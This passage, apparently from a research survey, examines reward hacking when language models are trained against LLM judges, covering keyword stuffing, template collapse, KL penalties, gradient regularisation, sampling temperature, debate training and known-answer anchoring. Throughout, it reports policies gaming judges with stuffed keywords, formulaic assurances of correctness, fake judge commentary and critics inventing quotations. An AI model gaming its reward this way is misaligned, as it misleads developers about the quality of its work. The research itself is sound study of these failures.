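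The swap test seems to target templates directly, so its failure to help is discouraging. But the post doesn't give the judge's prompts, the scores or the sampling temperatures for these runs. The cause could be what the judge was shown, the judge's ability or the difficulty of reading activations. The runs show that judge-based training on descriptions can collapse, but not whether giving the judge keywords would have prevented it.

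The DPO experiments drew on *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to describe behaviours they learned in earlier fine-tuning. An LLM judge scored the descriptions for accuracy from 1 to 10. The researchers also built preference pairs that ranked the correct description of a behaviour above a description of an unrelated behaviour.

Pairs like these could help with the footbridge task. For the council's report, training would favour the sentence about the bridge over the one about the school budget, and for the budget it would do the reverse, so no single sentence could be the preferred answer for both documents. Ordinary GRPO doesn't compare answers across documents in this way. But the pairs wouldn't directly penalise vague praise, because neither answer in a pair contains it. A developer would have to add it as a rejected answer.

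### What a keyword judge cannot check

A list of terms doesn't include the relations between them. For example, the sentence "The council has reopened the footbridge after the flood, ending the diversion and the closure, and has met the repair cost in full" uses every term on the list. If the bridge is still shut, the sentence is false, but nothing on the list contradicts it. Nothing on the list would contradict an invented repair cost either, because the list mentions a cost without giving the amount.

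Adding "still closed" and the sum of money would fix these two errors, but the list can't cover every possible error. The more facts it contains, the more it resembles a reference answer, and the judge may then reject true statements that it leaves out, as happened with Kumar and colleagues' news summaries.

The judge also can't detect copying, because it doesn't see the source. The report's opening line probably names the footbridge and the flood, so an answer that copied it would score well. A program outside the judge could still compare the answer with the source, as the rule against copied phrases did in the LinkedIn experiments.

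### Keyword stuffing

The policy isn't given the list, but it can usually predict which terms are on it from the document. If the judge rewards each matching term, the policy can stop writing descriptions and fill its answer with every prominent term in the document, which is called *keyword stuffing*. Like copying, keyword stuffing would go undetected by both a search for identical answers and a test that matches answers to documents.

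A checklist of attributes caused a closely related problem in the *ACTG-ARL* experiments. The privacy protections made the models worse at following the requested attributes, so Hu and colleagues added reinforcement learning with a reward for matching them. One single-line text scored 8 out of 8 on these attributes, while the real abstracts averaged about 300 tokens and the clinical notes about 450. The line was nothing like the documents the models were supposed to imitate, but the checklist had no item for resemblance to them.

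Their remedy, Anchored RL, keeps training the model on examples while it learns from the reward. The examples are the best of several candidate texts, so the model still practises writing normal texts. A developer could do the same in the footbridge task by mixing in good one-sentence descriptions. The developer would need a supply of these, and they would discourage stuffing only to the extent that they outweigh the reward.

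Wahi reports another case, in which a system that automatically rewrites prompts filled boilerplate with the judge's preferred vocabulary. In the later version of the system, the model that drafts changes retains the judge's objections to its previous drafts for up to three attempts. Wahi warns that such a loop can end up satisfying the judge instead of improving the task. No model's weights changed in these loops, so stuffing doesn't require reinforcement learning. The system also had to infer the judge's preferences from its verdicts, whereas a keyword judge's preferences are largely predictable from the document.

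#### Counting irrelevant terms

A program can make stuffing less profitable by penalising terms that aren't on the list. Precision here is the share of the answer's terms that appear on the list, and recall is the share of the list that appears in the answer. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer lists 20 terms from the report, including all five keywords. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 score is 0.4. A focused sentence with five terms, four of them keywords, has a precision, recall and F1 score of 0.8. Stuffing now scores lower, but a policy that guessed the exact five keywords could still score 1 without writing a sentence. The program would also miss synonyms, such as "pedestrian crossing" for "footbridge".

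*AgentTune* (2026), which covers training for agents that use tools, includes a weaker safeguard that caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved source. This would catch a completely unrelated answer, but not one stuffed with the source's terms.

### Recovering the input from the answer

A developer can also expose an empty answer by giving it to a model that can't see the source and testing what that model can learn from it. Someone who reads only that the footbridge report concerns a matter of local importance can't say what closed or why. The judge still has the full source when it checks the result, so the developer can penalize vagueness without withholding evidence from the judge.

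#### Questions for a reader without the source

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied empty openings, used this kind of check in a method called AVPO in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. The policy receives an activation from the end of a text of at most 64 tokens and tries to reconstruct the text. A separate model, the reader, receives only the reconstruction and answers one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. Another model wrote these questions beforehand, and the policy is never shown them. A judge then scores the reader's answers against the original text.

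Zhao and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted in March 2002. The reconstruction "an award ceremony was held" is true, but a reader couldn't tell from it who the host was. The reward also includes an F1 score for proper nouns and numbers, which penalises invented names as well as missing ones.

The researchers first trained each policy to reproduce texts, then ran several rounds of DPO on the combined reward, with eight candidate reconstructions per text. The table compares the policies before DPO with the best versions afterwards. "Heavy repetition" means at least half of an output's four-word sequences were repeats.

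| Activations from | Policy | Answer score | Same output for different inputs | Heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.458 → 0.608 | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.6% → 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 → 0.624 | 0.3% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 36.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.473 → 0.587 | 0.3% → 0.1% | 0.3% → 55.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 → 0.638 | 0.3% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 30.3% |
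| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 → 0.520 | 0.3% → 0.3% | 2.4% → 22.9% |

The policies did not collapse onto one output for every input. Counting identical outputs would miss a template with different names filled in, but such a template would probably lack the details needed to answer the questions. Repetition within individual outputs did become common. Repeating a point doesn't make questions harder to answer from the text, so the reward did little to discourage it.

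Qwen3-32B was both the reader and the judge in training and in the main evaluation, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model. The gains depended on DPO, since training only on the preferred reconstructions helped very little.

Copying is the goal when a policy reconstructs a text, but it would be a problem in the footbridge task, because a policy could return the whole report and the reader could then answer every question. The developer would still need a length limit or a rule against copying.

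#### Guessing the brief from the slides

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO to research and write business presentations. Part of the reward, which they call an *inverse specification reward*, comes from a language model that reads the finished slides and tries to reconstruct the original brief. A program compares this guess with the real brief:

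score = 0.40 × topic + 0.25 × audience + 0.15 × number of slides + 0.20 × themes

The topic score measures shared words, and the themes score also compares the guess with words from the topic. Together, they make up 60% of the total, so slides that repeat the topic's wording in their titles could score well even if they contained little else. The check can detect a presentation on the wrong subject but is much worse at detecting a shallow one on the right subject.

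The inverse specification score has only a fifth of the total weight, and other parts of the reward cover content, design and structure. In principle, slides that failed it completely could still earn 80% of the reward, though slides on the wrong subject would also lose points for relevance. A training run of 200 steps on selected data remained stable, but a run of 1,000 steps on the full dataset ended in mode collapse. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the collapse to the policy drifting too far without a KL penalty. The collapse shows that adding a test of recovering the input to a larger reward may not be enough, but it doesn't show that the test itself is bad, since it was only one part of the reward.

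#### Recovery without truth

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. A description scores higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Vague text that fits every activation would score badly, because it wouldn't contain enough information for the second model to reconstruct a particular one.

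*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in the activations, but this figure only measures how closely two lists of numbers match. Two models trained together on the council's documents could learn to use a sentence about spring weather to stand for the footbridge report, and the second model would then identify the report every time from a false description.

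Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' procedure makes such a code less likely at the start, because both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote. Training them together could still move them away from ordinary meanings. AVPO's reader offers more protection because training never changes it. If the policy wrote about spring weather, the reader would answer questions about spring weather, and the judge would mark the answers wrong.

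## Sampling temperature and limits on drift

A developer can still adjust training without changing the judge or its prompt. Sampling temperature affects how widely the policy explores, while the KL penalty and a newer method called gradient regularisation limit how far each update moves it.

A training project has three separate temperatures. The rollout temperature affects which answers the policy writes during training, and so which answers training can reinforce. The judge's temperature affects how much its score changes when it grades the same answer again. The finished model's temperature affects what users see but has no effect on training.

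### What temperature does to a template

At temperature T, a model chooses option i with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the p values are its original probabilities. Suppose the policy answers the footbridge report with a template 99% of the time and with an accurate sentence 1% of the time:

| Rollout temperature | Share of accurate sentences | Chance that eight rollouts include one |
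|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 31% |

GRPO can't promote the accurate sentence until it appears in a group. When it appears among seven templates, its advantage is +2.65 if the judge scores it above them and −2.65 if the judge scores it below. A higher temperature therefore helps when the policy's groups lack alternatives to the template, but not when the judge prefers the template.

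The table treats a whole answer as one choice, but a language model applies the temperature to every token. The figures hold if a single token, such as the opening word, determines which kind of answer follows. High temperatures also flatten the probabilities of the later tokens, which is how they produce incoherent text. Suppose that at each position one sensible word has 99% of the probability and 1,000 unsuitable words share the other 1% equally. At a temperature of 1, a 30-token sentence avoids all the unsuitable words 74% of the time. At 1.5, the unsuitable words have a combined probability of 32% at each position, and only about 1 sentence in 100,000 avoids them. The example exaggerates the effect, because real text usually has several sensible continuations, but it shows how a long tail of bad options can swamp the good ones.

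Developers can exclude improbable tokens by sampling only from the most probable ones. However, a rule that keeps the smallest set of tokens covering 95% of the probability would also exclude the accurate sentence's first word, because the template's first word already has 99% of the probability.

A higher temperature also favours rare exploits. If the policy writes a worthless but highly rewarded answer once in 10,000 attempts, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes that answer about 21 times as common, but the accurate sentence only 4.5 times as common. In the experiments with planted patterns, a pattern took hold sooner when the policy wrote it more often, so a higher temperature should make the policy find rare exploits sooner. Sampling about 36 rollouts at a temperature of 1 gives the same 31% chance of seeing the accurate sentence, and increases the expected count of both answers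 by a factor of 4.5. This requires 4.5 times as much sampling and judging, but doesn't garble the text.

### Evidence on rollout temperature

These predictions follow from the formula, but there is little direct evidence from training against a judge. Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges used a rollout temperature of 0.7, as did *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of limiting drift. *Rubrics as Rewards* used 1.0. Comparing these studies' results would reveal little about the effect of temperature, because their tasks, models and judges also differ. A proper test would repeat the same run at several temperatures and check the answers with an independent judge.

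*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from models trained on mathematics problems without a judge or correct answers. One reward was the policy's confidence, measured by how far its next-token probabilities were from uniform. Another was agreement, the share of seven rollouts that reached the same final answer.

Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed under both rewards, but in different ways. When the researchers rewarded confidence, the average entropy of the policy's token probabilities fell from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60, and its answers shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. When they rewarded agreement, accuracy on GSM8K reached 75.0% at step 60 and was 71.8% at step 120, then fell to zero by step 140. Entropy and length rose in this case, because the policy wrote long, varied text that led to the same final answer.

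More random token sampling might not have prevented the second collapse, because the policy was already writing varied text. The same problem would arise in the footbridge task if the policy reworded one stock description in many ways.

### The judge's temperature

A judge gives less consistent scores at a high temperature. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this on a fixed set of answers in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. A model rewrote neutral answers in three steps towards flattery and three steps away from it, which gave seven levels including the neutral one, and a judge scored the results at three temperatures. The variance of the scores for individual answers grew about tenfold, but the rank correlation between the average score and the intended level stayed near 0.88.

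This is encouraging for someone ranking large sets of answers, but less so for a training run that uses one score per rollout. A tenfold rise in variance makes the typical error about 3.2 times as large. Suppose one description deserves a point more than another and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. Scoring each description once puts them in the wrong order about 1% of the time, compared with about 23% when the errors are 3.2 times as large. Averaging ten scores for each answer would undo the increase, but would take ten times as many judge calls.

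Noise also changes what happens after a collapse. If all eight rollouts are identical, a noisy judge gives them different scores, but their advantages sum to zero and the updates cancel out. If the wording varies slightly, the updates no longer cancel, and GRPO promotes whichever wording happened to score higher, however small the difference.

A judge that scores consistently can still make the same mistake every time. Liu and colleagues calculated an average score from the judge's probabilities, so a judge that put 60% of its probability on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 would give a reward of 7.4. This removes sampling noise for judges that output a score directly, yet every policy trained with such a judge still hacked it. (A reasoning judge still has some randomness, because it samples its reasoning first.) Lowering a judge's temperature is a sensible way to get more reliable comparisons,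 but it doesn't correct a consistent preference for templates. Su's repaired grader isn't evidence against this, because he changed its prompt and temperature together.

### The finished model's temperature

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared policies at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but only when sampling answers for evaluation. GOPO is a variant of GRPO that keeps the order of the rewards and discards their size. The best rollout gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. Trained reward models supplied the rewards, and GPT-5 chose between answers from GOPO and GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps.

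For Qwen3-8B, GOPO's average win rate over eight checkpoints was 58% on summaries at a temperature of 0.1, and 57% at both 0.5 and 0.9. On chat, it was 55%, 53% and 53% at the same temperatures. GOPO's small advantage therefore hardly depended on the evaluation temperature. The comparison doesn't show whether either policy's answers got better or more varied as the temperature rose, since both policies always used the same temperature. Nor does it show whether a different rollout temperature would have changed the training.

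After a severe collapse, sampling from the finished model may not recover any correct answers. Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to be confident, then drew several answers to each problem and counted it as solved if any of them was correct. By step 120, the model solved 0.0% of the problems. Raising the temperature helps little at that stage. By the formula, if training has reduced the probability of a correct answer to one in a billion, a temperature of 1.5 raises it only to about one in a million. A higher temperature might make a collapsed model's sentences more varied, but developers who want accurate ones will usually have to return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain.

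### Experiments with a KL penalty

Experiments disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents hacking.

Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a dataset of school arithmetic problems. In some runs, a program checked the final answer. In others, the judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the problem, the correct answer, and the trained model's reasoning and answer. The reward also included points for following the required format. The KL penalty coefficient (beta) was 0.05. The table shows the trained models' program-checked accuracy on test problems.

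| Reward for correctness | Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The judge's score for the smaller policy rose sharply, but the policy's accuracy peaked early and its answers filled with needless brackets and markup.

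The KL penalty made a very large difference to the larger policy, but that result comes from a single run. For the smaller policy, the gain across three random seeds was only 3.5 points, less than the 3.8-point standard deviation of the runs without a penalty. The penalty also lowered this policy's score by 8 points when a program gave the reward, so a penalty that slows hacking can also slow learning.

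Liu and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on open-ended instructions with their largest non-reasoning judge and tried KL penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to the gold-standard judge, the policy hacked the training judge at every strength in much the same way as it did without a penalty. They note that this agrees with earlier work on trained reward models.

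| | Arithmetic runs | Open-ended runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | Llama-3.1, 8B |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned to output scores |
| Judge sees a correct answer | Yes | No |
| Beta | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Advantages divided by the standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Rollout temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Independent check | Accuracy | A stronger LLM judge |

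Both studies tried a beta of 0.05, so its value alone can't explain the disagreement. But the same beta doesn't mean the same strength, because only the open-ended runs divided the advantages by the standard deviation.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty suggests that neither study's penalty could have stopped a highly rewarded template in the long run. The arithmetic runs rescaled the judge's ratings from 1–5 to 0–2, so overrating an answer by one point added 0.5 to its reward. With a beta of 0.05, this matches the earlier example, where the template's odds eventually grew about 22,000-fold. In the open-ended runs, dividing by the standard deviation puts the advantages at least 2 apart whenever a group contains only two different scores. Even with a beta of 0.1, a gap of 2 would multiply the odds by about 485 million. Real groups contain more than two different scores,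 so the true factor may be much smaller.

If so, the penalty in the arithmetic runs probably worked by slowing the policy down, and the runs ended before it had moved far enough to do more harm. Training length would matter a great deal. The open-ended runs lasted up to 1,200 steps. For arithmetic, Ackermann and colleagues give times for two configurations, 84 and 88 minutes on eight GPUs, which can't be compared directly with a number of steps. Nobody has tested this explanation by extending the arithmetic runs.

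The tasks may also have mattered. An arithmetic policy can earn full marks by getting the sum right, and the judge could see the correct answer. Once most rollouts are correct, a trick can add little reward. In open-ended writing, an answer that appeals to the judge's tastes may always score slightly higher than a good one. But showing the judge a correct answer doesn't make a weak KL penalty sufficient. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained collapsed onto an empty opening despite a light KL penalty and a judge that saw a reference answer.

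The two studies' results also conflict less than they seem to. With the same KL penalty, the larger arithmetic policy scored 55.5% when the judge gave the reward, 17 points below the 72.4% it scored when a program did. The penalty limited the hacking in that run but did not prevent it.

Joarder and colleagues also trained with a KL penalty, but its beta was only 0.005, and it did not prevent the policies from collapsing under the confidence or agreement reward. When rewards were based on correct answers instead, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept about 98% of its best GSM8K score to the end of training, so the reward caused the collapse, not the length of training alone.

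### Limiting drift in other ways

Ackermann and colleagues also tested *reference resets*, which replace the KL penalty's comparison model with the current policy at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. The penalty limits how far the policy can move in each interval, but the policy can move much further overall. In theory, the best policy after k intervals with a penalty of beta is the same as the best policy without resets and with a penalty of beta divided by k, because each interval multiplies an answer's odds by the same exponential factor.

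On summaries of Reddit posts, where a larger reward model stood in for true quality, resets raised the win rate of a small model, Pythia 1B, over reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the fixed penalty didn't achieve this. A run with resets and a beta of 0.3 reached roughly the same training reward as one without resets and a beta of 0.06, as the theory predicts after five intervals, but it scored much higher on true quality. Resets didn't help Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose win rate went from 82.5% to 82.0%. The rewards came from a trained reward model, so the experiment doesn't establish that resets would work with an LLM judge.

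Joarder and colleagues combined the confidence and agreement rewards, which delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. They then added *KL-Cov*, which picks out the 2% of tokens whose probability and advantage are most strongly aligned, either both high or both low. It penalises changes in the probabilities of those tokens between updates and applies the ordinary GRPO rule to the other 98%. The idea is that a few tokens account for most of the loss of variety.

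With KL-Cov, the 1.5B model still had 88.9% of its best GSM8K score at step 340. Penalty strengths of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 worked about equally well up to step 280. The researchers take this as a sign that the method needs little tuning, but the small effect of a 200-fold change in the penalty also leaves some doubt about how the method works. Each result comes from one run, so variation between runs could account for part of the gain. The method also needs testing against an LLM judge, which may reward a template for reasons unrelated to the policy's confidence.

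### Gradient regularisation

The KL penalty limits distance. *Gradient regularisation* instead discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its weights would change the reward sharply. The gradient measures how quickly the reward changes with each weight. Training then maximises

expected reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The intuition is that some exploits depend on a quirk of the judge, such as a particular arrangement of brackets. A slight change to the answer loses the reward, so the exploit is a narrow peak. A correct answer should keep its reward when the policy expresses it a little differently, which makes it a broad hill.

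To apply the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues calculate the gradient, take a tiny trial step along it and calculate the gradient again. The difference shows how sharply the reward curves, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the real update. Both calculations use the same rollouts, so the penalty adds little time. In one set of experiments, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

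Under the LLM judge, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 17 points for the smaller arithmetic policy and 12 for the larger one. With the 1.5B judge, it also did about as well as training without regularisation under a stronger 4B judge. The researchers did not tune either penalty for the arithmetic task. However, the comparison was not entirely even, because they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and kept the better one, while the KL runs used the lower rate. This could explain some of the 17-point difference, but probably not all of it.

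The method's theory is less secure than its results. The proof assumes continuous actions with bell-shaped noise and a true reward that changes smoothly, but a language model picks discrete tokens, and one wrong digit can ruin an answer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the method could favour a broad region of answers that the judge overrates, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

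A generic template may be a region where the reward is nearly flat. If a judge can't see the council's report, it may give the same high score to vague praise in hundreds of different wordings. Small changes to the policy would then leave the reward almost unchanged, so gradient regularisation would barely penalise the template. After a complete collapse, every advantage is zero, so the reward gradient and the penalty are zero too.

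The same problem limits the use of gradient size as a warning sign. In the arithmetic runs without regularisation, the gradient grew as the policy began to hack the judge, so a sudden rise deserves investigation. A small gradient is harder to interpret, because it could come from a policy that describes the footbridge well or from one that has stopped mentioning it.

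## Stronger judges, opponents and outside checks

Temperature settings and limits on drift don't correct the judge's mistakes. They mainly change how soon the policy learns to exploit them. A developer who wants to keep the full source in the judge's prompt can instead try to reduce those mistakes, and the simplest way is to pay for a better judge.

### Stronger judges

Early evidence was encouraging. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The policy learned to exploit three of the four judge prompts, and only the most explicit one kept the judge's verdicts in line with a program's. When GPT-4o judged integration problems instead, the wording of the prompt mattered much less and the verdicts stayed close to mathematical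 correctness. The policy's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42%, so a judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the policy.

That comparison changed the policy and the task along with the judge, and the researchers stopped early because GPT-4o was expensive. They left open whether policies would get better at exploiting judges faster than judges got better at detecting the exploitation. GPT-4o was also the judge in Su's later experiment, where it rewarded headings and made-up background.

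Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a better controlled test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the judge within each subject. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as the reward.

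Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the rubric criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the importance-weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
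| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at step 450 (21.4 before training) | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and then slipped while the training reward kept rising. With the same judge, the exploitation rate in medicine rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

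The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. A judge that grades a criterion inconsistently will sometimes credit it wrongly even if the policy learns nothing, and each such credit counts as new. Some of the strong judge's 15% to 28% may also come from the panel's mistakes. When human experts graded a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with them about as well as the panel members did. Each configuration had only one training run.

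Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake, and three types each made up about a third. Suppose a criterion requires the footbridge sentence to name the bridge and say that a flood closed it. A judge might give full credit for the bridge alone, infer the flood from a mention of bad weather, or accept "a matter of local importance" because the topic is roughly right. This last mistake helps a template most. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often, but it costs substantially more.

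#### A better judge with the same rubric

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

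The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers satisfied more criteria, and few criteria penalised the errors that came with the extra text.

The size of the decline is less certain, because the prompt for the comparison without rubrics may have made the judges harsher on long answers. It instructed them to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one and to rate conciseness separately. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The stronger judge still reduced the decline. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 1 point with the strong judge and 2.3 with the weak one, and in science by 0.3 and 1.7.

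### A trained opponent

When the policy is among the most capable models available, a developer may have no stronger judge to use. Debate training turns the policy's own ability against its answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which includes training on an LLM judge's scores). The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which training never changed. A round works as follows:

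1. The policy acts as the *solver* and writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as the *critic*. It reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. The judge reads all three texts and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
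5. Training updates the one model on both roles.

The baseline leaves out the critic. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

In the baseline, the reward rose while accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy also developed something close to a template. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

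With the critic, this commentary did not take over. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lasted much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6% and training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is less certain than the stability because it rests on four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the statistical test treats several answers to one problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes the result look more certain than it is. Stability also matters more in practice, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

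Part of the stability could come from slower training. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver changed less at each step. But the solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held for a long time afterwards, which counts against this explanation. A baseline trained equally slowly would settle the question.

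#### The critic can hack the judge too

In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe preliminary runs without a word limit. The critic wrote long objections and won almost every round, and accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that ordinary solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this tolerable if the solver improves, because a developer would discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues expect the critic to hack the judge unless something restrains it. However, a word limit that blocks empty rhetoric can also cut short a useful explanation of a subtle error.

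Simpler changes failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy hacked it faster than the baseline did. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. Preliminary runs with a critic that stayed fixed during training did no better than the baseline, so the critic apparently has to adapt along with the solver. The analysts in *Debate as Reward* did not adapt this way, so that system's results provide little evidence about debate training.

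Weakening the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words made the policy hack it faster. Letting the solver reply to the critique offset much of this effect. But each extra turn adds text to generate, and debate already needed more steps than the baseline to reach its peak.

All these experiments used mathematics. In the footbridge task, a critic that had read the report could point out that vague praise mentions neither the bridge nor the flood, and a judge with the report could confirm it. A judge without the report would have to trust the critic. That would be risky, because in the experiments with the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and the judge was easily swayed, even though it could see the disputed text.

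### Known answers for a few prompts

A small supply of correct answers may help more than an elaborate judge. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used Qwen3-4B-Base as both policy and judge on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. The judge received a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when a program checked the answers.

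When the researchers continued training well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy's reasoning turned into formulaic assurances that its answer had to be right, and some solutions repeated the final answer over and over.

A repeat of the training included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for some problems. Accuracy remained stable when this was done for 10% of problems and slipped only slightly at 1%. The policy's input didn't show which problems these were, so it couldn't behave well on those alone.

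Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few checkable examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may matter as much. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a template with a wrong answer and 0.95 for a correct solution. The template's reward is then 0.04 higher. Now suppose the judge is shown the correct answer, and the probabilities become 0.001 for the template and 0.99 for the correct solution. The template's reward is then 6.9 lower, which outweighs its combined advantage on 99 problems where the judge isn't shown the answer.

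With these invented numbers, having known answers for about 0.6% of problems would be enough to remove the template's advantage. If the reward were the probability itself, about 3.9% would be needed, so 1% would not be enough. Ordinary GRPO would also remove most of the extra weight, because it divides each group's rewards by their spread, which Rentschler and Roberts did not do. A developer whose judge gives marks out of ten therefore shouldn't count on 1% being enough.

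The judge also needs the known answers early in training, before every rollout in a group follows the same template. It then has to use them. Zhao and colleagues' judge failed to use the answer it was given when it rewarded empty openings, a weakness that retraining a judge on truncated answers addresses. For the footbridge report, the known answer would be a description written by a person, which would have the usual drawbacks of a reference answer when many descriptions are good.

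### Errors that judges share

Adding more judges can dilute the mistakes of one, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Training runs have come closer to the second case. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards given by the policy itself and by three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before, because the policy found patterns that most of the judges accepted. Zhou's panel of three judges had failed in a similar way.

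*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) traced how a shared error gets into a policy. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance also tested stricter settings. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

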